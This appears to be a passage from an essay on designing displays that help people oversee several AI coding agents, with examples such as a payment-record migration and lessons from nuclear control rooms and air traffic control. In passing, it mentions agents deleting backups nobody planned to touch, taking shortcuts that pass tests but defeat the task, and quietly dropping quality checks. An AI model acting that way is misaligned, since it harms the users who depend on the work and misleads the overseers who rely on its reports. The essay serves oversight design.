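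If an observer asks an overseer "Why did you check that?" every time she looks at something, she will soon start checking more often. It is better to record the screen and go through the looks with her at the next natural break. She may still invent a reason for a glance that had none, so the observer should accept "I don't know" as an answer. The observer should also ask when she wondered about an agent but didn't check, because some of the most useful questions may take too much effort to answer with her current tools.

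The log below is invented. It shows what an observer might record if a more watchful developer ran the same three agents.

| Time | What she looked at | What started it | What she wanted to settle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:06 | Records agent's output | Her habit of checking new jobs early | Is it copying into the right database? | Yes, at a glance |
| 9:12 | Test agent's window | It had been quiet for longer than she expected | Is it working or stuck? | Stuck, with a question two minutes old |
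| 9:16 | Free disk space, in a fourth window | Memory of a copy that once filled a disk | Will all the records fit? | No, but she had to work it out |
| 9:22 | Files changed by two agents | She was about to edit one of them | Will their changes collide with mine? | Unclear after comparing two long lists |

At 9:16 the agent has copied 24% of the records and used 36% of the free space, but the developer has to get one of these figures from another window and do the division herself. The designer can turn this row into a requirement that a developer who has been busy elsewhere can tell, within a few seconds of glancing at the display, whether the records will fit and, if they won't, when the space will run out. This leaves the choice of graphic open, and the designer can test it on someone who hasn't been following the job.

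Each requirement also needs an action the developer could take, such as pausing the job to add storage. A question can come off the list if its answer wouldn't change what the developer does.

How often people ask a question is a poor guide to its importance. "Is it still running?" may fill half the log because it is easy to check, while a question that takes ten minutes to answer may appear once. The log also contains only the questions somebody thought to ask. To find missing questions, the designer can trace past incidents back to their earliest visible signs and, for each, write the question that would have led someone to look there. For example, the incident in the biology laboratory is a reason to add the question of whether the agent is using all the fruit flies, even though nobody may have wondered about it during the run.

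### Six questions for coding agents

The incidents and interviews described so far suggest a first list, which a team would then correct against its own log.

1. Will this job run out of anything before it finishes? It might be disk space, memory or money. To answer, an overseer needs to see how much is left and how much of the work remains.
2. Which agent will need me next? With some notice that the test-writing agent was about to ask something, the developer could have reread her instructions first.
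3. How soon could an agent reach a step that nobody can undo? A plan gives part of the answer. Deleting the backups was probably in nobody's plan, so she also needs to know which destructive actions the agent's permissions allow.
4. Are two agents about to change the same thing? They might be editing one file or filling one disk, and each agent's own window could look normal until they collide.
5. Has an agent just made a choice that later work will depend on? One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees described agents making an important technical decision, forgetting it hours later and making a different one elsewhere in the project.
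6. Will the finished work do what I asked, or will it only pass the tests? In the fruit-fly case, a note that the calculation had used data from one fly would have given the shortcut away.

The first question needs only measurements and arithmetic. The fifth and sixth require judgment about what the work is for, and for those a display can at most show the overseer the relevant evidence.

### Where the comparison with nuclear plants breaks down

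Kluge writes that an industrial process may show no visible response to an operator's action for seconds or minutes, and that some plants take many hours or even days to start. An AI agent, by contrast, can delete a folder in less than a second, so the nuclear operators' habits carry over best to things that build up gradually, such as disk use or spending. Overseers need to look for possible sudden deletions before they happen.

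Plant operators also learn how their particular plant behaves, and they have written procedures for routine work and even for rare events such as a start-up. A coding agent, however, may get a new kind of task every day, and its overseer may not know what rate of progress is normal. The display's estimate of normal progress would have to come from the plan or from the first few minutes of the run, and either could be wrong.

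Physical laws limit what a plant can do next, although Kluge notes that people understand the physics and chemistry of some industrial systems only imperfectly. The filling disk is also predictable, because it will keep filling unless something intervenes. But no trend would let an overseer predict that an agent copying records will go on to delete backups.

People who oversee agents also differ from nuclear operators. Kluge describes nuclear crews of two licensed senior reactor operators and two licensed reactor operators, who never work alone in the control room. A developer often oversees her agents alone, and no comparable licence exists. Thirteen of Dhanorkar and colleagues' 17 interviewees had programmed for at least seven years, but agents were so new that the researchers chose not to ask how long people had used them. A designer who looks for skilled monitors of agents may find people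 whose confident habits nobody has tested, so the log should record which checks revealed a problem.

In Kluge's account of refineries and chemical plants, field operators also walk around the equipment and check that the instruments are accurate. A display that repeats an agent's own progress report has no such check. The disk figure should come from the operating system and the number of copied records from the new database, so that the overseer can still see a problem when the agent's report is wrong.

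## Mapping the goals, limits and resources of the agents' work

The six questions for coding agents came from past incidents and from developers' accounts of their work, so a display built only on them could miss a problem nobody has met yet. Ecological interface design starts with a map of the work's goals, the conditions that must stay true while it goes on, and the resources people and agents have for doing it. Jens Rasmussen developed this kind of map at a Danish atomic energy laboratory. According to Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), he had also designed a control room for a Danish reactor and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits.

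### Why map the work and not the procedure

Operators learn to handle frequent events, and designers supply a procedure or an automatic control for some rare ones. Other events surprise everybody, and operators have to improvise. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, argue that these surprises matter most for safety. The Danish laboratory had reviewed 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents, and found that the errors behind them arose in situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have anticipated.

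Vicente and Rasmussen base the display on relations between quantities that hold while a system is working, because of how people built it and what they built it to do. A fault breaks at least one of these relations, whether or not anyone foresaw it. An operator who can see every quantity in that relation can tell that something is wrong before she knows the cause. Since nobody knows in advance which relation will break, the display has to cover all the ones that matter to the system's goals. Designers more commonly pick a set of events and work out what an operator would need to know in each, which leaves out every event they didn't pick. Vicente and Rasmussen note that operators may still overlook or misread a display that covers all the important relations.

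In *Work Domain Analysis*, Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005) use a house to explain the difference between recording what people do and mapping what they could do. An observer who records the residents' actions will probably note that they come in through the front door. A plan of the walls, doors and windows also shows how they could get in if they forgot their keys. This difference matters even more with AI agents, which choose their own steps and may choose different ones next time. A list of expected steps can be out of date within minutes, even though the limits on the job stay the same.

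### Five levels for twelve agents

Rasmussen's map, the abstraction hierarchy, describes one system at several levels, from its purposes down to its physical parts. Suppose twelve coding agents have to move a company's 12 million payment records to a new database. They start at 20:00 on Friday, and the company loses the old database at 18:00 on Sunday. Each agent gets 500 records at a time from a queue, then writes and runs code to convert and copy them. New payments go into the new database, but customers look up earlier ones in the old database until the move is over.

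From the top, the five levels that Rasmussen used for process plants would hold the following.

1. Functional purpose is what the work is for, together with the demands that the outside world places on it. No payment may go missing or change its amount, customers must be able to look up their payments throughout, and the move must end by 18:00 on Sunday. Data protection law limits who may read customers' details.
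2. Abstract function covers what flows through the system and has to balance. In a power plant this includes mass and energy. Here it includes records, money and permissions. Every record that leaves the old database must reach the new one or sit in a known place, and the amounts must survive the trip. An agent may use the access that a person gave it but may not create more.
3. Generalised function lists the jobs that keep those balances, without saying what equipment does them: reading, converting, writing, checking, switching customers over and, if necessary, undoing the move.
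4. Physical function is what the particular tools can and cannot do. The old database accepts 200 connections at once. Each agent's code uses ten of them and moves 25,000 records an hour.
5. Physical form is the particular things and where they are, such as the tables, scripts, servers, log files and backups.

The levels of the abstraction hierarchy also apply to software, though the word "physical" fits it loosely. In *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy*, Lorin (2022) fills in all five levels for a system that releases new software, with source files, packages and server clusters at the bottom. Lorin adds that ready-made monitoring tools can't supply the top levels, because somebody has to work out the purpose and abstract functions of each system.

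Each item is linked to the level above, which gives the reason it is there, and to the level below, which gives the means of doing it. For example, converting records serves the money balance and depends on what the conversion script can handle. The links join resources to ends and leave out actions. As Naikar and colleagues explain, a furnace belongs on such a map as a means of keeping warm, but going down to the basement to light it does not. Similarly, the map includes a script that can convert dates and amounts, but not "agent 4 runs the script and then the tests".

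One resource often serves several purposes. In Naikar and colleagues' example of a house, phone calls and the internet compete for a single line. Here, the agents and customers compete for the old database's connections. Suppose customers need 120 connections between 9:00 and 20:00 and 40 at night, and twelve agents need another 120. The database can handle the total of 160 at night but not the total of 240 during the day. If all twelve agents keep running on Saturday morning, some customers won't be able to see their payments.

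If the company runs only eight agents by day, it will miss the deadline. At 20:00 on Friday the agents are moving 300,000 records an hour, so the job looks set to finish at noon on Sunday, six hours early. But with eight agents, the daytime rate drops to 200,000. By the deadline the agents will have worked 26 hours at the higher rate and 20 at the lower, enough to move 11.8 million records. The last 200,000 will still be in the old database when the company loses it. An overseer who can see both limits could work this out on Friday evening, when no agent has anything to report, and ask for more time.

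Analysts disagree about whether automation belongs on such a map. Naikar and colleagues would include automation that people control and have to reason about, but would show only whether it is available and what it can do. The agents therefore go on the fourth level, along with their speed, cost and access. A pump's abilities rarely change during a shift, but a coding agent can write itself a new tool, so someone has to keep this level up to date while the job runs.

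### What can be measured

Vicente and Rasmussen point out in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* that people working with complex technical systems can't see the properties that matter to their goals with the unaided eye. For example, nobody can watch a payment go missing. Each quantity on the map therefore needs a data source, preferably one that the agents don't write to.

| Quantity | What should hold | Measurable? | Source |
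|---|---|---|---|
| Records in the new database, in the queue or set aside for a person | With those in the agents' hands, they add up to 12 million | Yes | Counts from the new database, the queue and the set-aside table |
| Records in the agents' hands | No more than 6,000 | Only the upper limit | Twelve agents times 500 records |
| Money | For payments already moved, each currency's total is the same in both databases | Yes | Sums from both databases |
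| Permissions | A person granted every one in use | Yes, but not whether the agent uses it properly | The company's access-control service |
| Connections | Agents and customers together need no more than 200 | Yes, for those in use now | The old database's server |
| Time | The remaining records fit into the remaining hours | As an estimate | The queue, recent speed and expected customer traffic |
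| Meaning | Each payment still belongs to the right customer | Partly | A person comparing samples from both databases |

The first two rows give a test for lost payments:

missing = 12,000,000 − (new database + queue + set aside)

Suppose the new database holds 7,400,000 of the 12,000,000 old records, the queue 4,589,000 and the set-aside table 2,000. That leaves 9,000 missing. The agents can be holding at most 6,000, so at least 3,000 have gone astray. If only 4,000 were missing, the agents could be holding them all. The counts must also come from the same moment, because at full speed the agents move 5,000 records a minute. Vicente and Rasmussen warn more generally that measurements are noisy and models inexact, so some mismatch appears even when nothing is wrong. They left it to later experiments to find out how well operators cope with this.

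Suppose the old database stores dollar amounts in cents, and an agent writes code that divides every amount by 100. Yen have no cents, so a payment of ¥5,000 arrives as ¥50. The code runs without errors, tests that use dollar payments pass, and the record counts match. But the yen total in the new database is a hundredth of what it should be. An overseer can catch this even if nobody foresaw a mistake about yen, but the map has to include money and keep the currencies separate.

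That dependence is the method's most serious weakness. Vicente and Rasmussen accept that designers can't map limits they don't know about. The table can also miss errors. A payment copied twice can hide a lost one, unless the count includes each payment number only once. The records and the money also balance when an agent attaches payments to the wrong customers.

### Habits, rules and reasoning

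Rasmussen also distinguished three ways in which people control their actions, and each needs something different from a display.

Skill-based behaviour is practised action that needs little conscious thought. It works best when people can act directly on what they see, for instance by dragging a slider to slow the agents and watching the number of connections fall. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar cue prompts a known response, such as pausing the agents when the set-aside table passes 5,000 records. Each cue has to correspond to one state of the work. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person reasons from an understanding of how the system works. Vicente and Rasmussen would show the abstraction hierarchy on the screen to support this reasoning, so that the overseer doesn't have to keep a network of causes in her head.

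An overseer can use the same reading in three ways. In the terms that Surfing Complexity explains, the number of connections can be a signal that she tracks with very little interpretation, a sign that she responds to by applying a rule, or a symbol that she reasons with.

Rules fail when a cue stops matching the state behind it. At Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level was a sound guide to the coolant under normal conditions. Once the coolant began to boil and pockets of steam formed, the level became misleading, but the operators kept relying on it. The rule "The record counts balance, so the payments are safe" fails in the same way when the yen mistake occurs.

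Vicente and Rasmussen want displays to let people rely on perception where they can, because it is quick and rarely far wrong. They cite an experiment in which Brunswik had people judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. More of those doing arithmetic got exactly the right answer, but their answers varied more than ten times as much because some were far off. People also prefer to rely on what they can see, which makes omissions from a display dangerous. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people diagrams of possible faults with some of the branches missing. People tended to ignore the missing faults, and so did technical experts. Telling people to consider what was missing reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. In Smith's study of management decisions, people with an incomplete diagram did worse than people with none.

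A partial map could therefore be worse for an overseer than no map. If the display shows the record counts but not money, she may feel more confident that all is well than a colleague who has only a log to search. Listing what's missing should help, but the diagram experiment suggests it won't fully solve the problem.

Vicente and Rasmussen state that the argument for perception also depends on operators having long experience with the system and on the interface serving a single application. Neither condition holds for an overseer whose agents get a new job each week. She can form habits only if different jobs share the same cues, for example if "in, out and unaccounted for" looks the same whether the agents are moving payments or photographs.

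Evidence that people think in these levels is weaker. Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies of troubleshooters, chess players and nuclear operators whose spoken reasoning fitted an abstraction hierarchy, usually starting at a high level and narrowing down. But the hierarchy has room for almost any line of thought, so it would fit most of what people say. Experiments with displays are needed to test whether overseers do better with the levels on screen.

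### A hierarchy of the agent's intentions

Mapping every job by hand takes time, and agents already break their goals into smaller ones. In *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, Simões-Marques (2026) proposes showing overseers that breakdown as a live map with four levels, instead of a progress bar labelled only "Processing".

| Level | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Why: the person's overall intent |
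| Abstract function | Logic: plans and causal models |
| Generalised function | Tools: the specific programs the agent calls and the actions it takes |
| Physical form | Execution: data flows and code |

The proposal also includes "semantic checkpoints", where the agent presents its interpretation of its sub-goals for a person to confirm before it acts. These are meant to catch an agent that has drifted from what its user intended. Simões-Marques's paper is an argument and describes no working display or test with overseers, so it can't show whether the map would help them.

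Having four levels instead of five is fine, since Naikar and colleagues report useful maps with three, four and five. More importantly, this hierarchy follows the agent's plan, while Rasmussen's describes the work that the plan is about. Simões-Marques wants the interface to make constraints visible, but none of the four levels includes a quantity that has to balance. With the yen mistake, the overseer would see an orderly chain from "move the payments" through "convert the amounts" to a script that had finished. A checkpoint wouldn't help much either, because she did want the agent to "convert the amounts".

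The agent's own breakdown still shows what it intends to do next, which is particularly useful when its sub-goals show that it has misunderstood the request. It would be more useful next to the limits of the work. If an agent planned to double its connections on Saturday morning, an overseer who could see both the plan and the limits would know that customers were about to lose their connections.

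### Can a map work without physical laws?

Conservation of mass holds in a power plant whatever the operators want, but no law of nature prevents an agent from dropping a payment. In 1992, Vicente and Rasmussen called it an open question whether their method would work outside process control. Designers have since tried it in other fields. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) mentions aviation and a display for army command and control. The army display includes ammunition and vehicle speeds, which are physical quantities, so it only partly answers Vicente and Rasmussen's question.

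Naikar and colleagues offer a better distinction, between causal limits, which come from the laws of nature, and intentional limits, which come from laws, policies, conventions and people's aims. The limits in process plants are mostly causal, while those in hospitals and offices depend much more on intentions. The payments job has both kinds. The limit of 200 connections acts like a physical limit unless somebody changes the setting. The rule that the money must balance comes from bookkeeping, but software can check it exactly. Law and company policy determine who may read customers' details.

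Rasmussen later gave the levels broader names to suit work that depends on intentions. "Abstract function" became "values and priority measures", which can include a budget or a risk limit as well as flows of mass and energy. Naikar and colleagues recommend looking for these in policies and planning documents, and asking both the managers who set the rules and the engineers who know the tools. People who have done a job for years may have forgotten the reasons for its rules, so the analyst has to keep asking why. Someone in finance might explain that the old database keeps cancelled payments because auditors need them. The analyst can then add to the map a limit that an agent tidying up the data could easily break.

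Intentional limits can support predictions. In Naikar and colleagues' example of a house, the residents want their income to exceed their spending. They earn $500 a week and spend $450, so one resident can predict that another will turn down a hobby costing $100. But the prediction works only if the other resident respects the rule. An overseer can't assume that an agent will respect its rules, since part of her job is to find out whether it does. Rules are therefore more useful for noticing an agent's breach than for predicting one.

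A company can enforce some rules by restricting an agent's credentials. An agent told not to delete payments may still be able to delete them, but one whose credentials don't allow deletion can't do so unless it obtains others. The rule then works more like a physical limit, which the overseer can use to make predictions. The permissions row of the table also becomes more important, because a new credential would be the first sign that the limit no longer held.

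This answer doesn't work when the purpose is vague. Naikar and colleagues put systems such as public websites, where each user decides the purpose, at the far end of their range. They consider these very difficult, if not impossible, to map except in general terms. A request to "make the settings page easier to use" has the same problem. The designer can map the files, the budget and the permissions, but there is no quantity that must balance once the page is easier to use. Software can detect some failures of judgment by counting. In the biology laboratory, it could have compared the number of flies in the average with the number in the experiment, which should have matched. To detect other failures, a person has to look at the work.

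The method is also less exact than its neat levels suggest. *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* argues that the method has methodological and conceptual problems even in power plants, including vague definitions of the levels and the links between them. *Modelling work domain knowledge with the combined use of abstraction hierarchy* refines the method and demonstrates it on a simplified cooling system, but warns that the refined version would not transfer easily to systems centred on human activity. Naikar and colleagues found that some analysts put safety on the top level and others on the second.

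For a display, including a quantity on the map matters more than choosing its level. A team can check for missing quantities with little effort by having two people map the same job separately and compare the limits they found. Even that is too much for a ten-minute job whose result the developer can throw away, where a spending cap and tight permissions will usually be enough. The effort is worthwhile for moving 12 million payment records over a weekend, especially if the company will move other records later and can reuse most of the map.

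## Drawing limits and trends so that trouble shows early

A map of the payments job gives the designer a list of quantities and the relations between them. If she shows each quantity only as a number, the overseer has to remember the relations and do the arithmetic. Vicente and Rasmussen call this the single-sensor-single-indicator approach, and say it was the traditional way to design control rooms. They compare it to tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms while reading 15 meters, three for the position of each arm, each lace and the shoe. The meters supply plenty of data, but a person reading them would struggle to notice a broken lace. An ecological display draws the relations themselves, so a shape on the screen changes when a relation does.

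### A tank drawn as a funnel

Vicente and Rasmussen worked this out on DURESS, a simulated process that heats water. Two streams, each with a pump and three valves, feed two reservoirs, and each reservoir has a heater. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40°C and the other at 20°C while meeting an outside demand for water from both. Adjustments take effect after a delay. Either stream can supply either reservoir, so opening a valve for one reservoir may disturb the other.

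Conservation of mass determines what happens to the amount of water in a reservoir:

rate of change of volume = (mass flowing in − mass flowing out) / density

In the graphic for this relation, a horizontal bar at the top shows the inflow, a bar at the bottom shows the outflow, and a scale at the side shows the volume. A line joins the ends of the two bars. When the flows are equal, the bars are the same length, so the line is vertical, and the volume holds steady.

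Now suppose the operator opens a valve, so that 8 litres a second flow in and 5 flow out. The top bar grows longer than the bottom one and the line leans outwards, making the figure look like a funnel. Most people can see that the funnel will fill up. The slope of the line also shows how fast, which here is 3 litres a second. If the reservoir contains 70 litres and can hold 100, it will overflow in ten seconds. The operator sees the line lean while the water level is still normal, and she can drag the valve's pointer back until the line is upright again.

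A similar figure shows the energy flowing in and out, with separate bars for the heat from the incoming water and from the heater. A diagonal line between the two figures connects them to the temperature, which depends on the energy per litre of water. The angle of the diagonal depends only on the volume. If the temperature drifts and the angle has changed, the operator should check the flow of water. If the angle hasn't changed, she should check the flow of energy.

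These figures can also reveal a fault that nobody anticipated. If the reservoir springs a leak, the level falls even though the inflow and outflow bars may still match and the line may still be upright. The operator can see from this inconsistency that something is wrong, even without a leak alarm.

### One agent's budget

The company in the payments example might give each of its twelve agents $200 to move a million records. By 6:00 on Saturday, ten hours after the start, one agent has moved 250,000 records and spent $80. A budget meter would show a comfortable-looking 40%, even though the agent has done only 25% of its work. At this rate, its whole share will cost $80 / 0.25 = $320, so the money will run out when the agent has done 200 / 320 = 62.5% of the work. If it keeps moving 25,000 records an hour, that will happen at 21:00 on Saturday.

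The designer can draw this as a box whose width is the share of the work the agent has done, from 0 to 100%, and whose height is its budget, from $0 to $200. A solid line from the bottom left corner shows the agent's spending so far, and a dashed line continues it at the recent rate. The agent will finish within its budget if the dashed line reaches the right side of the box, but will run out of money first if the line reaches the top. Here it reaches the top less than two thirds of the way across, which the overseer can see without reading a number.

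A faint line from the agent's current position to the top right corner shows the rate of spending that would finish the work on budget. The agent has $120 left for 75% of the work, or $1.60 for each percentage point, and so far it has spent $3.20 a point. The overseer can see that a small saving won't be enough. She might look for waste in the agent's code, switch it to a cheaper model or ask for more money.

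An alarm set at 80% of the budget would sound at 16:00, with half the work done and enough money left for five more hours. The box shows the problem at least ten hours sooner. An alarm on the projected total would sound just as early as the box, but that single figure wouldn't show how the agent spent the money. For example, a second agent might also have spent $80 on 25% of its work, including $40 on reading old code and writing a conversion script before it moved any records.

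| Share of work done | First agent has spent | Second agent has spent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $16 | $48 |
| 15% | $48 | $64 |
| 25% | $80 | $80 |
| 100%, projected from the last ten points | $320 | $200 |

The second agent is on course to finish exactly on budget. Dividing $80 by 0.25 projects a total of $320 for each agent, so an alarm based on that figure would be false for the second. In the box, the second agent's line jumps at the start and then climbs gently towards the top right corner. The overseer can tell the two agents apart if the designer keeps each whole line on screen and projects only from its recent part.

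How much of the recent past a projection should use depends on how far ahead the overseer has to plan. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) discuss a similar question about displays for pilots in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*. A display for avoiding a mountain has to include the seconds an aircraft needs to start climbing, but a display for planning a whole flight can leave them out. A projection from the last five minutes would swing every time the agent retried a failed batch, and one from the last 15 hours would be slow to reflect a sudden rise in costs. The ten percentage points in the table correspond to four hours' work, a reasonable first choice for a 40-hour job.

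The same box works for other things that can run out, such as the disk space in the invented hour with three agents. An overseer who has learned to read it for money can read it for disk space too.

Quantities that must balance exactly suit the funnel figure better. For each currency, the designer could draw one bar for the total value of the moved payments in the old database, draw another below it for their value in the new one, and join the ends. The dollar line would be upright. After the yen mistake, the lower yen bar would be a hundredth of the length of the upper one, so the line between them would slant sharply. This figure requires no guess about the future because the two totals have to agree now. The budget box, by contrast, assumes that the agent's next thousand records will use as much of the budget as the last thousand, which may not be true.

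### Tests on simulated plants

Vicente and Rasmussen published the DURESS display without test results, and wrote that only an experiment could confirm that it was an improvement. *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, a thesis that also used DURESS, found no earlier experiment that compared a display based on the abstraction hierarchy with any other kind.

*Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes a longer, six-month study in which people ran a later version of DURESS with either an ecological display or a more traditional diagram of pipes and instruments. They started the process up, tuned it, shut it down and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. Overall, the ecological display helped people detect faults faster, diagnose them more accurately and compensate for them faster. The length of the study makes novelty an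 unlikely explanation. But individuals differed substantially, so a team can't assume that every overseer will benefit.

Professional operators have also done better with such displays. Cha and colleagues report that operators scored higher and diagnosed faults better with Jamieson's petrochemical display than with the existing one. Jamieson's display also included information about the operators' tasks, so the limits and causal relations may not account for all of the improvement.

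The most relevant experiment for anticipation is by Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*. Six licensed crews from a nuclear plant used a full simulator of the same type of plant. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, and because the ecological displays covered only the turbine side, the results concern the six turbine operators. They worked with three kinds of display:

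- a computer version of the plant's original wall panels
- an improved version with small trend graphs and some combined graphics
- the ecological display

Plant procedures could resolve only three of the six scenarios. In each scenario, trouble first developed for five to ten minutes without an alarm, and the operators then spent another 30 to 40 minutes dealing with it. An expert awarded them points for taking actions that specialists had chosen in advance, and the researchers adjusted the scores for how difficult the operators had found each period.

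The ecological display had a marked advantage only before the first alarm in scenarios that no procedure could resolve. The type of display made little difference when a procedure applied or once the alarms had started. This pattern was statistically significant (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores. Averaged over all situations, the type of display made no significant difference (p = 0.41).

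Lau and colleagues had also expected an advantage after the alarm in the unfamiliar scenarios. They suggest that by then the operators were partly carrying out decisions they had already made, and all three displays had the same controls for doing so. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results.

This evidence is encouraging, because the period before the first alarm matters most for overseers of agents, but it is thin. Each operator contributed one score for each combination of display, type of scenario and phase, and Lau and colleagues used a plot to identify where the advantage lay. The expert scored the operators while watching them, and so presumably knew which display they had. Operators could also expect something to go wrong within minutes, so the result is a poor guide to how they would perform in the fourth hour of a quiet shift. The scores measured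 whether operators did the right things, which isn't quite the same as whether they predicted what would happen.

### Joining the plan to the radar

Air traffic controllers in the United States traditionally saw aircraft positions on a radar screen and the planned order on paper flight progress strips. To check whether the traffic was following the plan, a controller had to find each strip's aircraft on the radar. Moertl, Canning and colleagues, in *Workload and Performance in FOPA*, tested a planning aid that connected the two. Controllers arranged electronic tokens on one screen, and aircraft in the same group took on the same colour on the radar. When a controller slid the cursor down the planned sequence, each aircraft lit up on the radar in turn. If one lit up in the wrong place, the controller knew it was out of sequence and where to intervene.

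Twelve experienced controllers each planned two busy periods of traffic, one with the aid and one with paper strips. They had unlimited time to plan before the traffic started moving. A second controller, the same person every time, then carried out the plan for 20 minutes, and both controllers rated it. During the first ten minutes, the plans made with the aid received only marginally better ratings (p = 0.055). During the second ten, when controllers had to adapt their plans to the traffic, the aid had a clear advantage. Both controllers also reported a lower workload with the aid.

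The controllers finished their initial plans several minutes sooner with the aid, though the reported difference is 323 seconds (about 5.4 minutes) in one of the team's papers and 6.3 minutes in the other. Much of the time saved may have come from a button that put the aircraft in a rough initial order. All but one of the controllers used it.

The second paper, *Aiding Planning in Air Traffic Control*, counted what the controllers did on the radar screen. With strips, they measured distances 108 times, against 56 with the aid, and moved aircraft labels 661 times, against 520. They often repeated these actions in bursts. These results support the idea that the aid relieved them of some of the work of matching two sources of information, but the button and the distances listed beside each token must also have helped. The ratings are weaker evidence than a measure of delays or conflicts, since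 both raters knew which method the planner had used.

A display for agents could connect the plan to the work in a similar way. When an overseer pointed to a step in an agent's plan, the display would highlight the files or records that the agent had changed during that step. Any changed file or record that was never highlighted would contain a change that didn't belong to any step.

The controllers in this experiment did not have to keep aircraft apart, because a second controller did that. Moertl and colleagues accept that one person doing both jobs might not find the aid useful. Many developers who run agents alone are in that position, because they plan the work, answer questions and deal with sudden trouble themselves.

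### Do the benefits depend on surprise?

The nuclear experiment suggests that ecological displays help mainly with unforeseen events, but the other studies suggest a slightly broader benefit. The faults in the six-month DURESS study included routine ones, and the planning aid helped with ordinary traffic, most clearly once controllers had to revise their plans. The displays seem to help when people have to work out what is going on, and to add little when a procedure already gives the answer.

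A budget is a useful example for explaining the box, but a spending cap and an alarm on the projected total would usually be enough to manage one. Unforeseen faults, such as the yen mistake, are a better reason to build an elaborate display.

### Clutter and training

A display that shows every relation on the map can overwhelm its user. Anokhin (2017) describes one control-room display as too crowded with information for people to understand the situation easily. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* reports several usability concerns from 25 years of work with the method, including some from its authors' own projects.

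Combining related readings in one figure should reduce clutter, and controllers using the planning aid spent less effort moving overlapping labels. But the new figure helps with clutter only if it replaces existing displays. Van Paassen and colleagues explain that instruments and training in aviation are so standardised that a new display must at first be added to the old ones. The operators in the nuclear experiment also had to use traditional displays for the parts of the plant that the ecological ones didn't cover. A team that adds twelve budget boxes to twelve scrolling terminals will probably make its clutter worse.

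How much training people need depends on how unfamiliar the display is. Lau and colleagues gave their licensed operators seven hours of training. The air traffic controllers did better with the planning aid after less than two hours' practice, although they had used paper strips for about ten years on average. The aid dealt with aircraft, routes and sequences, which they already understood. For systems like DURESS, Vicente and Rasmussen expected operators to need instruction as well as practice, particularly for faults they had never met.

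Overseers can probably learn to read the budget box in a few minutes. Learning what normal work looks like is harder, since an agent that spends $40 before moving a record may be wasting money or preparing carefully. New overseers could see examples of both by replaying a few finished jobs, including some that went wrong.

### Faulty readings

A combined figure depends on several readings, so one bad reading distorts the whole shape. If the outflow meter in DURESS sticks at a low value, the funnel seems to be filling while the level stays the same. The operator can't tell from the picture whether the meter or the reservoir is at fault, but she knows something needs checking.

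She loses even that clue if the designer calculates one reading from the others. Suppose the display for the payments job calculates the number of records the agents hold by subtracting the other counts from 12 million. The total will then always come to 12 million, and the display will never show a missing payment. The designer should measure each figure in a balance separately, or at least mark which ones are calculated.

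Late readings are a less noticeable problem. The agent in the budget example spends $8 an hour. If its billing data arrive three hours late, the display shows $56 instead of $80 at 25% completion and projects a total of $224, so an overrun of $120 looks like one of $24. The designer can avoid this by comparing spending with the work done at the same moment and ending the solid line there. The completion figure also has to be right. If the agent has done only 20% of the work rather than 25%, the money will run out when the work is half done.

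### When the picture flatters the advice

Some displays also show a program's recommendations, and a neat layout can make them look better than they are. The planning aid's button sorted aircraft by their time or distance to a chosen point but did not account for conflicts between them, so controllers had to check and adjust the sequence. But the sorted tokens formed the same tidy column whether or not anyone had checked them. Moertl and colleagues didn't test how often controllers would accept a bad sequence.

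The budget box could mislead an overseer in the same way. Suppose a program recommends switching the agent to a cheaper model and draws a new dashed line that leaves the box through the right side, with a final cost of $190. The line looks as convincing as the old one, but it depends on the program's guess about how many records the cheaper model will convert wrongly and have to redo. A fan of possible lines, from the cheapest plausible outcome to the most expensive, would show that uncertainty. The measured part, the predicted part and the recommendation should each look different.

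Showing the limits that any recommendation has to respect also helps. Van Paassen and colleagues describe a display that marks the area where a pilot can place a new point on the route and still arrive on time. If a program suggested a point outside that area, the pilot would see at once that it was wrong. A point inside the area would meet the time limit but could still be a bad choice for other reasons. If the program and the display used the same wrong wind forecast, a bad suggestion could also fall inside the area. The limits are a better check on the advice when they come from different data.

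Vicente and Rasmussen warn that the user of an ecological display has to "trust the designer", who decided which properties to show. The budget box shows cost and progress but not quality. If the agent stopped checking its conversions, each record would cost less, and the line would bend towards the right side of the box. The overseer would see the budget problem going away but would not see the work getting worse, unless the figure for money or a sample of finished payments was displayed beside the box.

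## Choosing what stays on screen, what interrupts and what is looked up

A display for twelve agents can't fit a budget box, a set of balances and a plan for each agent, plus everything else on the map of the payments job. If the designer leaves something off, the overseer will learn about it only from an alert or by looking it up. To choose well, the designer needs to know how much people notice when information is always in view, and what happens to their work when it isn't.

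### Looking through a keyhole

The human factors researcher David Woods described the keyhole effect, in which a person has to decide where to look next without seeing the rest of the system. Braseth and Fernandes (2024) present overview displays as a remedy in nuclear control rooms. The overview shows the main readings for the whole plant, and each operator's workstation provides the detail and the controls.

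Suppose the overseer of the payments job opens agent 7's window to read an error. She can't see the other eleven agents while she reads, so she may miss a change in one of them. She also can't compare the agents with each other. If all twelve slowed down at the same moment, the cause is probably the database and not agent 7, but she couldn't see that from agent 7's window. An alert or a query would help only if somebody had already thought to compare the agents' speeds.

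### Finding trouble before the alarm

An industrial trial in 2004 measured how often operators noticed a problem before an alarm sounded. The Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, a research group of companies and universities led by Honeywell, ran the trial with NOVA Chemicals at an ethylene site in Alberta. *Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface* (Errington, DeMaere and Wade, 2005) describes the two interfaces compared. According to Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006), ten operators used a traditional interface and eleven used the consortium's design. Each group worked on a simulator of its own plant, with the interface it used every day.

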